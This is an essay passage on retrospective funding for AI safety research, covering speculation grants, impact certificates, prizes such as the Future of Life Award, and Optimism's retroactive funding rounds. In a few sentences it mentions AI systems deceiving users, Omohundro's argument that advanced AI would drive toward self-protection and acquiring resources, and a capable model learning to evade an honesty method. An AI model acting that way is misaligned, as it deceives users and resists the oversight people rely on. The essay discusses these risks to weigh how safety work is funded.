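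| Recommenders' value for Alice's $50,000 grant | Amount returned | Alice's new budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| $33,000 | $99,000 | $249,000 |
| About $16,700 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Nothing | Nothing | $150,000 |

Alice therefore keeps her budget intact if her grant is a third as valuable per dollar as the best use of money in the round. If Tallinn chose a smaller total, Alice would need a better grant to keep her budget intact. If she is also a recommender, the fund leaves out her own estimates when it sets her budget. She receives none of the money herself.

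The fund calls Alice's claim an "impact future", but its payment depends on whether the recommenders think giving money to the Beta Institute is a good idea, not on impact that has already happened. A main round takes about six to eight months, so they may have some early results, but they are mostly forecasting, as Alice did. Alice does best by predicting what they will think, and a grant they dislike shrinks her budget even if it turns out very well five years later.

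The recommenders also have little time. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the fund asks them for about 30 hours and that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications. That is about nine minutes per application. He spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many in past rounds, and still felt short of time.

Lightcone Commons uses a simpler version of this rule. If a grant-maker with a special budget gives a project $10,000 immediately, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round refills that budget. The organisers encourage funders to enlarge the budgets of people whose grants later look excellent, and to refill part of the budget when a project narrowly misses. Evaluators on the platform also earn 2% of the money that funders direct on their advice, so they share $400,000 if $20 million moves this way.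 Evaluators can therefore make money from a good reputation, but they are paid for persuading funders now, whether or not the grants later succeed.

### Grants that nobody should make

A speculator's budget can't lose more than the grant, however much harm the grant does. One of the two people who wrote the 2022 objection to impact markets pointed this out under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. A speculator who cared only about her budget might therefore back a dangerous project for a 10% chance that it would look far better than everything else in the round.

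The formula makes this worse. Suppose speculators have made grants of $1 million in total, $50,000 of it Alice's, and Tallinn has set aside $1.5 million to refill their budgets. If her gamble succeeds, the recommenders might consider it 100 times as valuable per dollar as the best of the other grants. They measure everything against the best dollar, so if the other grants are on average half as good as the best of them, their combined $950,000 counts as only $4,750. Alice's grant counts as $50,000, so she receives about 91% of the $1.5 million, or $1.37 million. A 10% chance of that is worth $137,000, for a grant that took $50,000 from her budget.

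Alice is less tempted than an investor would be, because she can't spend the money on herself. Speculators usually want influence in order to do good, so one who knowingly funds a harmful project to gain influence defeats her own purpose. Speculators also tell one another about their decisions, the fund may change the settlement rule, and a bad grant can damage the reputation of whoever recommended it. These restraints depend on choosing speculators carefully, which is easier with 40 people than in an open market.

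### People without savings

Gleave's advice to save up or secure funding first is sensible, but only the second option helps a researcher without savings. Back-payments can't cover her rent while she works. She is also less likely to receive them, because the finished projects that funders see come disproportionately from people who had savings, a salary or a partner with a job. Even a fund that judged all finished work fairly would pay mostly those people.

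The Long-Term Future Fund commonly offered new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry. A fund that made back-payments at that rate, or only reimbursed expenses, would pay researchers nothing extra for the risk of going unpaid.

Speculation grants handle this risk better because the speculator's budget bears it and the researcher gets her money early. The fund can make one as soon as a week after an application, and most organisations get the money within a month of approval instead of waiting for the main round. Lightcone Commons describes its quick grants as a way to insure projects against being turned down later. In both systems, the researcher doesn't have to find a buyer for finished work.

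Individuals can still have trouble getting such a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends money for independent researchers only if a registered charity, known as a fiscal sponsor, agrees to receive it for them. The manager who announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure said that many of the grants its managers were most excited about, including some to individuals, had also created the most legal risk for CEA, which housed the fund. Over time he had begun to consider only grants that CEA could easily handle. He was complaining about unusual grants in general, not back-payments.

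For a US charity, paying an individual for finished work could be even more awkward. A charity has to use its money for its charitable purposes, and with an ordinary grant it can point to a plan, ask for a report and recover unspent money. Someone who has finished the work can spend a back-payment on anything. The charity would have to justify the payment by what the work achieved or by what such payments encourage, and Zhang's reassessment of his own grants suggests that judgments of what work achieved can be uncertain.

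Lightcone Commons accepts individuals, and one of its services signs contracts with recipients that aren't charities. The Transformative AI Fund also takes applications from them at any time. EA Funds, which runs the fund, wants it to pay early and tolerate failure.

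## Awards for averted catastrophes and payment after the AI transition

Grant funds that pay for finished work usually do so within a year or two. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, pays people for things they did decades ago. Some writers want funders to promise money for AI safety work now and pay it after the world has safely made the transition to advanced AI. In both cases, somebody has to decide who deserves credit for preventing a disaster.

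### The Future of Life Award

The Future of Life Institute gives an award to people who made the present much better than it might have been and received little recognition at the time. According to its *Future of Life Award*, Jaan Tallinn provides the $50,000 that each winner receives.

The first award, in 2017, went to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who had died in 1998. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force his submarine to the surface. By most accounts the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov refused to agree. The second award, in 2018, was for Stanislav Petrov, who had died the year before. He was on duty in 1983 when the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and he judged the report to be a false alarm.

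| Award | Recipients | Achievement | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Vasili Arkhipov | Preventing a nuclear strike in the Cuban missile crisis | 1962 |
| 2018 | Stanislav Petrov | Overriding a false missile warning | 1983 |
| 2019 | Matthew Meselson | Campaigning for the Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 |
| 2020 | Viktor Zhdanov, William Foege | Helping to eradicate smallpox | 1979 |
| 2021 | Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon, Stephen Andersen | Protecting the ozone layer | 1980s |
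| 2022 | Eight people, including Carl Sagan and Paul Crutzen | Discovering and publicising nuclear winter | 1980s |
| 2023 | Five makers of the films *The Day After* and *WarGames* | Reducing the risk of nuclear war through storytelling | 1983 |
| 2024 | James Moor, Batya Friedman, Steve Omohundro | Early work on computer ethics and AI safety | 1980s onwards |

The awards to the 24 recipients, at $50,000 each, total $1.2 million over eight years. An unexpected reward can lead to more work in two ways, one of which is by supporting the recipient's next project. That was impossible for at least eight of the recipients, who had died before their award.

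The other way an award can work is by changing what people expect, but the money has little effect there either. Suppose Arkhipov had known in 1962 that his family would receive $50,000 in 55 years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that promise would have been worth about $265 to him.

The Institute's staff describe the award in terms of gratitude and telling stories that inspire other people, not as a financial incentive. One of them, Richard Mallah, says that saving the world often comes from doing the right thing when you are in the right job. That describes Petrov well. The next person in his position will probably be a duty officer with a few minutes to decide, who won't be thinking about prize money but may remember how people regard Petrov now. By his own account, his superiors reprimanded him at the time for not keeping his log properly.

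The Institute also pays $3,000 to anyone whose nominee wins. This payment works like an inducement prize because nominators know about it before they start looking for an overlooked hero.

### Judging what didn't happen

Paying late is supposed to make judging easier, and for smallpox it did, because doctors could count cases before and after the campaign. The Institute credits eradication with saving 200 million lives. But even 35 years after Petrov's decision, the Institute wrote only that his judgement "may have prevented a nuclear strike". More waiting won't settle whether it did, because nobody can find out what another officer would have done, or how Soviet leaders would have reacted to a report of an attack.

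If the transition to advanced AI goes well, most people who worked on safety will be in Petrov's position. They may be able to show that a method stopped a particular model from deceiving its users, but it will be much harder to show that the world would have ended without it.

The 2024 award avoided this problem by rewarding ideas. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024), the institute looked for people who represented both the best scholarship and the practical application of computer ethics and AI safety. Moor, a Dartmouth philosopher who received the award posthumously, argued in "What Is Computer Ethics?" that computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do almost any task, and that they therefore create "policy vacuums", situations for which nobody has made rules. Friedman, of the University of Washington, founded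 value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into a technology while designing it.

Omohundro's contribution is the closest to technical AI safety. He argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to share certain drives, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The shutdown problem, the subject of one of the 2022 contests, grew out of this kind of reasoning. By 2024 the judges could see how many researchers had taken up his idea, which is strong evidence of its influence but not evidence that it has made anybody safer.

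Established scientific bodies have also begun to reward this work. Robohub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave Russell $25,000, partly for his leadership in creating the field of AI safety. Russell was already well known as a co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The recognition probably mattered much more to him and to Omohundro than either sum did.

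### An AI safety Nobel Prize

In June 2026 Chen included a Nobel Prize for AI safety in *sixteen schemes for ai safety*, a list of project ideas. The most ambitious version is to persuade the Nobel Committee, or the body that gives computing's Turing Award, to add the subject. The Nobel route looks closed, because the Nobel Foundation decided against adding any more prizes after Sweden's central bank founded the economics prize in 1968.

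Chen's more modest version is a new prize with separate categories for technical research, policy and movement building. He suggests perhaps $1 million per prize, though he thinks the honour would matter more. He would like prominent judges, ideally the chief executives of AI companies and the heads of major safety organisations. He says the prize would help universities take the field seriously, help researchers agree on which work is valuable, and encourage outsiders to try working in it. Chen warned that the ideas on his list ranged from very confident to completely harebrained, and he did not mark which were which.

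He would award the prize every quarter because AI is developing quickly. Three $1 million prizes a quarter would cost $12 million a year, about a third of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute in 2025. If 1,000 researchers had equal chances of winning, each could expect an average of $12,000 a year. That isn't enough to live on, but the prize, unlike the Future of Life Award, would be awarded often enough for researchers to take it into account.

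Under the quarterly schedule, judges would either reward very recent work, with little evidence of how it held up, or keep returning to the same older work. Nobel committees often wait decades, until other scientists have confirmed a discovery and built on it. In an August comment on Delaney's post about prizes, Chen described a yearly version, which would give the judges more time.

Chen also wrote there that people who like prizes overestimate the importance of a large prize pool. He thought the book review contest on Astral Codex Ten was better at finding good writers than Open Philanthropy's contests, which paid much more. In his view, organisers neglect finding entrants, giving them quick feedback and making it easy to take part. Another reader replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige, which seems right for the first few years, when few people have heard of the prize.

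Chief executives of AI companies would attract attention as judges. But some of the best policy work may argue for restrictions on their companies, and its authors could reasonably doubt they would get a fair hearing. Delaney instead suggests that employees of AI companies provide the money and independent outsiders choose the winners by clear criteria. Researchers who would hesitate to take a grant from a company's leaders might then accept a prize.

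### Waiting until alignment is solved

Delaney also considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment. A varied panel of safety researchers would award it only if they agreed with high certainty that somebody had solved the problem. Delaney doubts that a single prize at the end is the best approach, since progress will probably come in many small steps.

An advantage of paying late, on this view, is that advanced AI could do much of the judging, so funders wouldn't have to use scarce experts to read applications now. For alignment, though, this works only if people can trust the AI judges, and a funder who is unsure whether alignment has been solved can't be sure the judges are trustworthy. AI judges would be safer for work that people can check, such as a proof or a piece of hardware.

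### A chain of buyers

A billion-dollar prize paid after the AI transition comes too late to cover a researcher's rent this year. Drescher's *Chaining Retroactive Funders* proposes spreading the wait over several buyers. The first retroactive funder buys a certificate from an investor, as in any impact market, and can later sell it to a second funder who has made a binding promise to buy it. Further buyers can follow. Seen this way, an early retroactive funder is another investor, with a different attitude to risk and profit.

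Drescher's example is cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells. These companies need a lot of research that they can't yet afford. They could sign an agreement with an organisation such as Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs commit part of their future wealth to charity. If a company later sold shares to the public, it would use some of the proceeds to buy certificates for useful research from those who funded it. The company would pay only if it succeeded, when it would have far more money than it does today.

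The later buyer has to pay enough to cover the first funder's losses on certificates that turn out to be worthless. Drescher suggests that if one project in five fails after the first funder has bought its certificate, the later buyer might pay 120% of the first price. That is slightly too little. A funder who buys five certificates at $100 each and can resell only four needs $125 for each to break even, before any return for waiting.

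A member of the Impact Markets team later suggested making payment for AI safety work depend on humanity's survival. Funders could pay if humanity has survived another year, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work), or a year with AGI. Funders with different time horizons could buy from one another.

### What a distant payment is worth now

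Suppose a funder promises to pay $1 million for a certificate at some future date. A buyer today has to consider the wait and the chance that the funder won't pay. The certificate is worth the following amounts to a buyer who could earn 10% or 30% a year elsewhere.

| Wait | 10% a year, payment certain | 10% a year, payment 50% likely | 30% a year, payment certain | 30% a year, payment 50% likely |
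|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $909,000 | $455,000 | $769,000 | $385,000 |
| 5 years | $621,000 | $310,000 | $269,000 | $135,000 |
| 10 years | $386,000 | $193,000 | $73,000 | $36,000 |
| 20 years | $149,000 | $74,000 | $5,300 | $2,600 |

Doubt about payment halves an award's value once, however long the wait. Over long periods, discounting reduces the value more, and rates near 30% aren't absurd for people who hold shares in AI companies or need money urgently.

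Drescher calculates that investors who could earn 30% a year elsewhere would lose interest if payment took more than eight or nine years, but the limit in her example should be less than three. In that example, a retro funder would succeed with one project in ten and a specialist investor with one in five. Suppose each project costs $10,000 and takes another $10,000 worth of time to check. The funder would spend $200,000 per success by making grants, so it can pay that much for a finished one. Drescher compares the investor's $100,000 profit on a success with the $10,000 grant to a single project. But the investor has to back and check five projects for each success, at a total cost of $100,000, so a $200,000 payment only doubles the investor's money. Earning 30% a year elsewhere would do the same in about two years and eight months.

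That leaves little time to judge research. Drescher estimates that it takes two or three years to see whether a scientific paper has found readers, about ten years for most of its impact to become clear, and fifteen years before experts stop revising their opinion of it.

A chain doesn't remove these losses. If the buyer at step $k$ holds the certificate for $t_k$ years, wants a yearly return of $r_k$ and sees a chance $q_k$ that the next sale will happen, then a final payment of $F$ is worth

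$$V = F\prod_k \frac{q_k}{(1+r_k)^{t_k}}$$

at the start. Suppose the last funder will pay $1 million in year 10, earlier buyers take over in years 2 and 5, everyone wants 10% a year, and every sale has an 80% chance of going through. The second buyer will pay up to $497,000 in year 5, the first up to $299,000 in year 2, and the investor up to $197,000 at the start. If the research itself has only a one in four chance of producing something the first buyer wants, the investor's limit falls to about $62,000.

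Every additional sale adds another chance of failure, so a chain of sales helps only if some buyers are more patient or more generous than the investor. If the second buyer is a charity satisfied with 3% a year, the investor's limit rises from $197,000 to $274,000. A buyer who would be happy to keep the certificate even if nobody ever bought it from her helps much more, because the earlier sales then no longer depend on the last funder.

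### Payment that depends on survival

Making payment conditional on human survival doesn't affect an investor's choice between certificates and shares, because shares are also worthless if everyone dies. The risk that people survive but the promise loses its value does count against certificates, for instance if a government takes over the funder or money no longer matters much. For a researcher deciding whether to give up a salary, the risk of extinction also counts, since she could have spent the salary beforehand.

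Humanity's survival also shows very little about the value of any one person's work. Suppose a researcher's project raises the chance that humanity survives by one in a million, which would be a major achievement for one person. If the funder pays $1 million to every safety project on a list provided that humanity survives, her contribution raises her expected reward by only $1. She has an incentive to get on the list, but hardly any to do work that matters. That incentive has to come from judges who can distinguish her contribution from everyone else's. The survival date only determines when those judges meet.

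Judging projects years later helps guard against the harmful gambles that critics of impact markets feared. Judges in 2040 could refuse to reward a project that looked brilliant in 2027 but turned out to speed up a dangerous arms race, though they still couldn't fine its backers.

### Would a future society pay?

Some people expect rewards that nobody has promised. In a LessWrong discussion under a short post by the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa, participants considered how to prepare for a future in which property rights might not survive AGI. One possible answer was to build up goodwill by helping now. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, expected that if things go well, many people will want to reward those who helped. He said he would spend a good share of his own resources on such rewards and on simulations of past people. He later estimated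 a roughly 70% chance that, if humanity comes through well, future civilisations will spend a decent amount on retroactive rewards.

Kwa was pessimistic that a future society would pay. By the time it decides, it already has the benefit, and paying would cost it something without changing what anyone did in 2026. Under causal decision theory, people should choose the action with the best effects, so the society has no reason to pay unless it wants to encourage somebody else.

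On the rival view, what matters is what kind of society it is better to be. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man stranded in the desert. A driver offers him a lift if he will pay her once they reach town. Once in town, the man gains nothing by paying. But if the driver can read faces, she will leave behind anyone who wouldn't pay, so the people who reach town are the ones who pay. Habryka thinks future people will find this argument persuasive. He compared it to the theory of evolution, which people come to accept as they learn more, and he was very confident that future people would reject any theory on which later rewards can never act as an incentive.

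The comparison with the driver is weaker for AI safety, because researchers can't observe a society that doesn't exist yet to judge whether it will pay. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, one of the leading alternatives to causal decision theory, made an objection of this kind. He accepted for the sake of argument that pure causal decision theory is wrong, but pointed out that the correct theory might still imply that rewarding people who lived before advanced AI gives them practically no incentive. Nobody can do the calculation, partly because nobody has fully formalised the theories. Dai also doubted that very intelligent people necessarily become good philosophers. Habryka agreed that the incentive might be negligible but thought this fairly unlikely.

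Researchers' expectations about payment could be self-fulfilling. If they work harder because they expect to be paid later, a future society that reasons like Parfit's traveller has a reason to pay them. If they ignore the possibility, their work didn't depend on payment, and the same reasoning gives the society no reason to reward it. Kwa made this point in practical terms, saying that both sides would need to believe in such rewards the way they believe in property rights.

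### Whether anyone has been paid like this

Habryka argued that rewarding good work afterwards is normal, and that people at any workplace would think badly of a manager who refused to do so because the achievement was a one-off. Kwa answered that an employer has a reputation to protect, so its decisions are never really one-off. Another commenter knew of no workplace that rewards people for good work after they have left. Habryka replied that most people feel they shouldn't cheat even in the last round of a game, when they have no reputation left to protect. Kwa thought they feel this because being trustworthy is useful in general, and that the feeling wouldn't extend to paying strangers from the past on philosophical grounds.

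Kwa also argued that large material rewards for doing good are historically rare, citing a list by the AI model Claude in which scientists and reformers mostly receive statues and honours. The list is one-sided. It includes Marie Curie, but she received money with her two Nobel Prizes, and in 1921 American women raised about $100,000 to buy her a gram of radium. The British Parliament gave Edward Jenner £10,000 in 1802 and £20,000 in 1807 for introducing smallpox vaccination. One commenter mentioned the long tradition of giving wealth and titles to victorious commanders. After Admiral Nelson died at Trafalgar, Parliament granted his brother, and the earls who succeeded him, £5,000 a year, and the payments lasted well over a century.

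Large rewards have precedents, but these fit Kwa's explanation better than Habryka's. Parliament decided on the rewards within about ten years of each achievement, while it still needed admirals and doctors and could expect them to notice. A society that has come safely through the AI transition may never need anyone to do that work again.

Habryka's side has a better argument from how little the rewards would cost. Kwa said he would feel much more confident if an AI company, a state or somebody else likely to control a large part of the future had mentioned paying at least a hundred-millionth of all reachable resources for each one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe. At that rate, the total would be 1% of those resources even if safety work had turned certain catastrophe into certain survival. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, someone who reduced the risk by one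 in a million would receive 200. A civilisation that rich could afford to pay this out of generosity, without settling any question in decision theory.

Rewards on that scale are hard for a researcher to value, however. If everybody in such a future is very rich, an extra fortune would improve her life much less than $20,000 would now. The prospect would mainly attract people whose plans require enormous resources.

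Kwa thought it plausible that AI safety researchers would win at least as many prizes as campaigners for nuclear disarmament have, but he was less sure that the prizes would come with resources. He offered to sell Habryka shares in his own future prizes if Habryka believed they would be worth at least 1% of the value of Kwa's work. The shares would amount to an impact certificate funded retroactively in the distant future. Kwa doubted that they could agree on a price, because both had much more urgent uses for money.

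## Evidence from outside AI safety

The largest experiment with retrospective rewards has paid for blockchain software. Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has rewarded finished work since 2021. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of its first four rounds at over $100 million. Economists have also studied older prizes in farming, mathematics and other sciences, where there have been enough awards to compare winners with similar people who won nothing.

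### A promise to pay for useful software

Blockchain networks depend on free software that often earns its developers nothing. In July 2021 the Optimism team and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed to pay for such software once it had proved useful. Buterin reasoned that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful." The team promised to spend all its profits from ordering users' transactions on such experiments, though it had none yet.

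The proposal gave the decisions to a "Results Oracle", a body that would commit to rewarding valuable projects. Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding* describes two ways it could pay. Experts could divide a fixed sum among the best projects, or the oracle could pay through a token issued for each project. Early supporters could buy tokens before the reward and gain from it, like the holders of an impact certificate. The rounds that followed used the first method and paid projects directly, so developers had to support themselves until the vote, like the entrants in the AI safety contests.

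Optimism chose people with a good reputation in its community as voters and called them badge-holders. Each had one equal vote.

| Round | Money | Recipients | What badge-holders voted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, late 2021 | $1 million | 58 of 76 nominees | Projects, by quadratic voting |
| 2, early 2023 | 10 million OP | All 195 nominees | Projects, by average vote |
| 3, late 2023 | 30 million OP | 501 of 643 | Projects, by median vote |
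| Developer tools, 2025 | 8 million OP budgeted | 97 of 242 applicants by July | Formulas |
| Applications, 2025 | 8 million OP budgeted | 200 of 325 applicants by July | Formulas |

Buterin (2021), in *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, describes Optimism's first round of retroactive public goods funding (RetroPGF) as a vote among 22 people. The median award was $14,670, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1*. In the second round, 69 of 71 badge-holders voted. The median award was 22,825 OP (Optimism's own token), and the top tenth of recipients received over 140,000 OP, according to ChainCatcher's *Optimism announced the voting results of RetroPGF 2*.

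### Looking for seventeen votes

In the third round, the programme grew too large for its voters to handle. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) reports that reviewers rejected 967 applications for breaking the rules, up from two in the previous round. Many probably came from people who had just received free tokens in an Optimism giveaway and hoped for more.

Even after that, the 145 badge-holders had a month to consider 643 projects. Carl Cervone's group, Open Source Observer, analyses data on open-source software. His *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (2024) examined 21,813 anonymous votes and found that the average badge-holder had voted on about 200 projects. At 20 minutes per project, that would take 67 hours.

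A project's payment depended on the median of its votes, and it received nothing unless at least 17 people voted on it. Applicants therefore went looking for voters. In a small informal poll, badge-holders reported receiving more than 15 private messages each from applicants, and several people called the round a popularity contest. One team obeyed the instruction not to contact badge-holders and had four votes near the end of the round. Within a day of posting about the project on Twitter, it had twelve, which was still too few. Another applicant complained in *RetroPGF Round 3 Feedback Thread* that teams without experience of governance and lobbying were at a disadvantage.

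The median also produced odd results. Immunefi, which helps projects find security flaws, received 52 votes with a median of 130,000 OP. If one of the six badge-holders who gave it zero had abstained, the median would have been 165,000. With 52 votes, the median is the average of the middle two, which must have been 95,000 and 165,000, and removing a zero leaves the higher one in the middle. On average, a zero vote cost a project about 2,000 OP. Small votes had a similar effect, so a badge-holder who gave a little to many projects she liked could lower the payment to one she thought excellent. Cervone found that well-known projects with few detractors did best.

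The payments were also fairly even. A recipient in the top 1% got about 300,000 OP and the median recipient 45,000. The largest award, 660,000 OP, went to Protocol Guild, a group of more than 100 people who maintain Ethereum, so each contributor got roughly 6,000. The 112 individuals who applied shared 1.7 million, or about 15,000 each. If the value of software varies as much as its use does, the voters paid too little for the best work relative to modest work.

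An AI safety programme could avoid some of this by taking fewer entries and assigning each one to several readers, which Optimism had not done. Reputation would be a bigger problem than it was for Optimism, because badge-holders could check how many people used a piece of software, while a panel that can't follow a theoretical paper has little to go on except the author's name.

### Better voting rules

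Researchers have examined in two studies whether a different rule would have resisted manipulation. Briman and colleagues show that voters could gain by misstating their views under all four rules used up to Round 4. Suppose one voter thinks project A should get 75% of the money and project B 25%, while the only other voter wants B to get everything. Averaging their votes gives A 37.5%. If the first voter claims to want 100% for A, A gets 50%, which is closer to the 75% he thinks is right.

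Their preferred replacement adds imaginary votes to the real ones before taking each project's median, and adjusts the imaginary votes until the payments add up to the budget. Under this rule, nobody can gain by lying when there are more than two projects. They tested it on artificial ballots and on simplified data from Round 4, in which 108 badge-holders divided 8 million tokens among 229 projects. It was harder to manipulate than the old rules, but its advantage over the median rules on fairness and accuracy was often too small to be statistically significant.

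*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by an Optimism Foundation grant, instead recommends quadratic voting. Under this system, a project's score is the sum of the square roots of the tokens each voter gives it. A voter who puts 100 tokens on one project adds 10 to its score. Two voters with different favourites can cheat by each splitting 100 tokens equally between the two projects. Each favourite then gains $2\sqrt{50}$, or about 14.1, instead of 10, a 41% increase in each voter's influence. Yu and colleagues think such deals would be less tempting if the voters changed often.

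They also simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. When projects colluded, the damage score was about 0.25 for quadratic voting and over 9,000 for both average and median voting. That gap is hard to accept as it stands, because under an average, projects can take a large part of the fund only if their supporters control a similar part of the votes. Much of the gap may come from how the formulas treat voters outside the colluding group. In the average and median attacks, these voters give every project the same tiny amount, while in the quadratic attack they keep their real preferences.

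Neither study helps with judges who sincerely make the same mistake. Briman and colleagues measured accuracy by starting from a "true" division of the money and adding each voter's independent deviations, so combining the ballots cancels out much of the error. AI safety judges tend to have read the same papers and worked at the same few organisations. If they all overrate the same approach, any of these rules will overfund it. A funder would probably gain more by choosing judges who disagree with one another than by choosing among these rules.

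### Voting on formulas

After Round 3, Optimism narrowed the subject of each round and moved towards metrics. In Round 4, which distributed 10 million OP in 2024, badge-holders weighted measures of a project's use, and software turned the weights into payments. In 2025 they chose between whole formulas written and run by Open Source Observer. Cervone describes one of these as favouring tools that many other projects depend on. Payments came monthly for six months.

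The change removed much of the need to lobby. In Round 3, applicants had reported their own metrics, often flattering ones that nobody could verify or compare, whereas the formulas used public data. The difficulty became deciding what the numbers meant. For example, it is hard to tell from a count of the projects that import a library whether each one relies on it or could rewrite it in an afternoon.

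One aim of the 2025 programme was to increase deposits in applications on Optimism's family of networks. Deposits in the applications that applied to the programme rose by about $800 million between January and June. But deposits across all the networks rose by only $417 million, so those in other applications must have fallen by roughly $380 million. Some of the growth was probably money moving between applications. Excluding Uniswap and Morpho, which each brought in large sums, deposits in the funded group fell by $235 million.

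That case is useful for AI safety because it may have happened without anyone cheating. A funder who paid organisations for each new researcher they trained would partly reward them for recruiting from one another. The measure closest to Optimism's would be the adoption of safety benchmarks, since a funder can count the developers who use one. But AI companies choose which test results to publish, and they have reason to prefer tests on which their models do well. A formula based on adoption would then reward authors for making such tests.

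Open Source Observer revised the formulas during the programme in response to feedback. Such revisions make gaming harder, but a developer who has planned six months of work around a formula can lose money from a change made in good faith.

### Whether developers worked more

Optimism had trouble finding out whether its rewards changed what people did. In 2024, after five rounds, Open Source Observer said in *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* that it had struggled to measure the programme's success. Cervone, in *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far*, found that the number of developers on rewarded projects had grown since Round 3, even compared with similar blockchain projects that had never received a reward. But badge-holders had picked projects that were already doing well, and those might have grown faster without the rewards.

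For the 2025 programme, evaluators also interviewed dozens of recipients. Part-time developers working alone often said the money had led them to choose their free software over other work, and one said he would not have worked on his tool that year without it. Independent developers who already worked full-time treated it more as a cushion. Large, established applications rarely changed their plans. This fits the earlier argument about Mary, the imaginary star who already has all the money she can use. The recipients were talking to people connected with the programme that paid them, so their answers deserve some discount. The evaluators suggested that a better test would be to pay a random half of the borderline applicants and compare them with the rest.

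The developers who responded could predict their payments from public data and were paid monthly, advantages that AI safety researchers mostly lack. In the break-even formula, $t$ was therefore short and $q$ was high. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be a monthly reward for maintaining software that many researchers use, which a funder could copy almost directly from the programme. Optimism's success with part-time maintainers is little evidence that retrospective rewards would work for a researcher with a two-year theoretical project.

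Payment in tokens added the risk that the tokens would lose value. At the prices the evaluators used, a million OP was worth about 580 ether in Round 4 and about 410 in the first half of 2025, so a developer who received the same number of tokens got around 30% less in ether.

### The pause

Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* (2025) described the return on these rewards as unclear and announced much smaller budgets for the next season, 3.65 million OP for developer tools and 1.35 million for applications. Neither round took place, and Optimism's *Season 9* (8 January 2026) announced that the programme would stop for at least a year while the organisation focused on its core software and business customers.

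According to Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026), the programme had committed 81.4 million OP by August, out of 859 million set aside for it. The forecast for the year to April 2027 is zero. About 778 million OP remain in the reserve, but in January the Optimism Foundation said it might propose using some or all of it for something else.

In 2023, developers had about as much reassurance of future payment as any retrospective funder has offered. The programme was backed by a fifth of all the tokens and had already paid out twice, but the payments stopped when the organisation's priorities changed. An AI safety funder who wants researchers to rely on money several years away would need something like the endowment that the National Research Council suggested for prizes. Most funders would be reluctant to set one up, because it would mean giving up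 control of their money in a field that changes so quickly.

### Medals for farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held yearly competitions for farm machines between 1839 and 1939. Judges tested the inventions and awarded medals or money to the best. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, matched a century of these awards with patent records.

They found that prizes drew many more competitors and that patents also increased. The Society might have offered prizes for whatever kind of machine inventors were already improving, which would make a simple comparison misleading. For part of the period, however, a strict rotation fixed the prize categories regardless of what was fashionable, and the effect on patents was especially clear in those years. They also concluded that inventors switching from other kinds of machine couldn't explain the increase.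 The money prizes were worth over a million pounds in modern prices, according to an early version of the study from 2008, but medals had a larger effect.

The published paper's conclusion, quoted in *Economics of Innovation* (2012), adds that research usually costs more than the prize. Its example is the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. The 26 teams spent roughly $100 million in total, or about $3.8 million each. If all had an equal chance of winning, each team's expected prize would have been about $385,000. Most of them must have wanted something besides the prize money.

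Farmers used the gold medal to choose a reaper, so the Society's small prize gave machinery makers access to a much larger market. A medal for AI safety would need people in the farmers' position, such as employers who hire the winners or AI companies that adopt the winning method. Judges at the trials could also see whether a reaper cut the corn, jammed or injured people standing nearby. Judges of a method for making a model honest may not know for years whether it works. Awarding a medal too early could lead companies to trust a method that fails when a more capable model learns to get round it.

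The Royal Society of Arts gave thousands of prizes for inventions and at first refused to reward anything with a patent. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan matched awards from 1750 to 1850 with patent records and found that people whose inventions could make money usually took out a patent and ignored the prizes. The Society eventually lost faith in prizes and campaigned for better patent laws.

Few AI safety researchers would patent their ideas, but an engineer who can make models more reliable can earn a high salary at an AI company. A safety prize may therefore attract people with fewer alternatives. This matters less than it did for the Society, because a philanthropist mainly wants work that companies won't pay for. It matters more if the same few people could do both kinds of work, since the prize then competes with company salaries.

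More recently, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) tested how to divide prize money in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, using an innovation contest run with a large life sciences company. Some entrants competed for a single prize, while others competed for the same total shared among the ten best entries. The single prize produced ideas that were significantly more novel. But employees of such a company still have a salary if they lose, whereas an independent researcher deciding whether to give up months of income would probably prefer ten smaller prizes. A single prize would also reward the boldest entries most, and in AI safety those may include the harmful gambles that worried the critics of impact markets.

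### Five years and permission to fail

The strongest evidence for trusting people with a good record comes from a study of funding given in advance. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses scientists instead of projects. At the time, it appointed them for five years, was lenient at the first review, and phased out funding over two years if it did not renew them. The National Institutes of Health typically funded a specified project for about three years, and a scientist whose renewal failed could lose the money at once.

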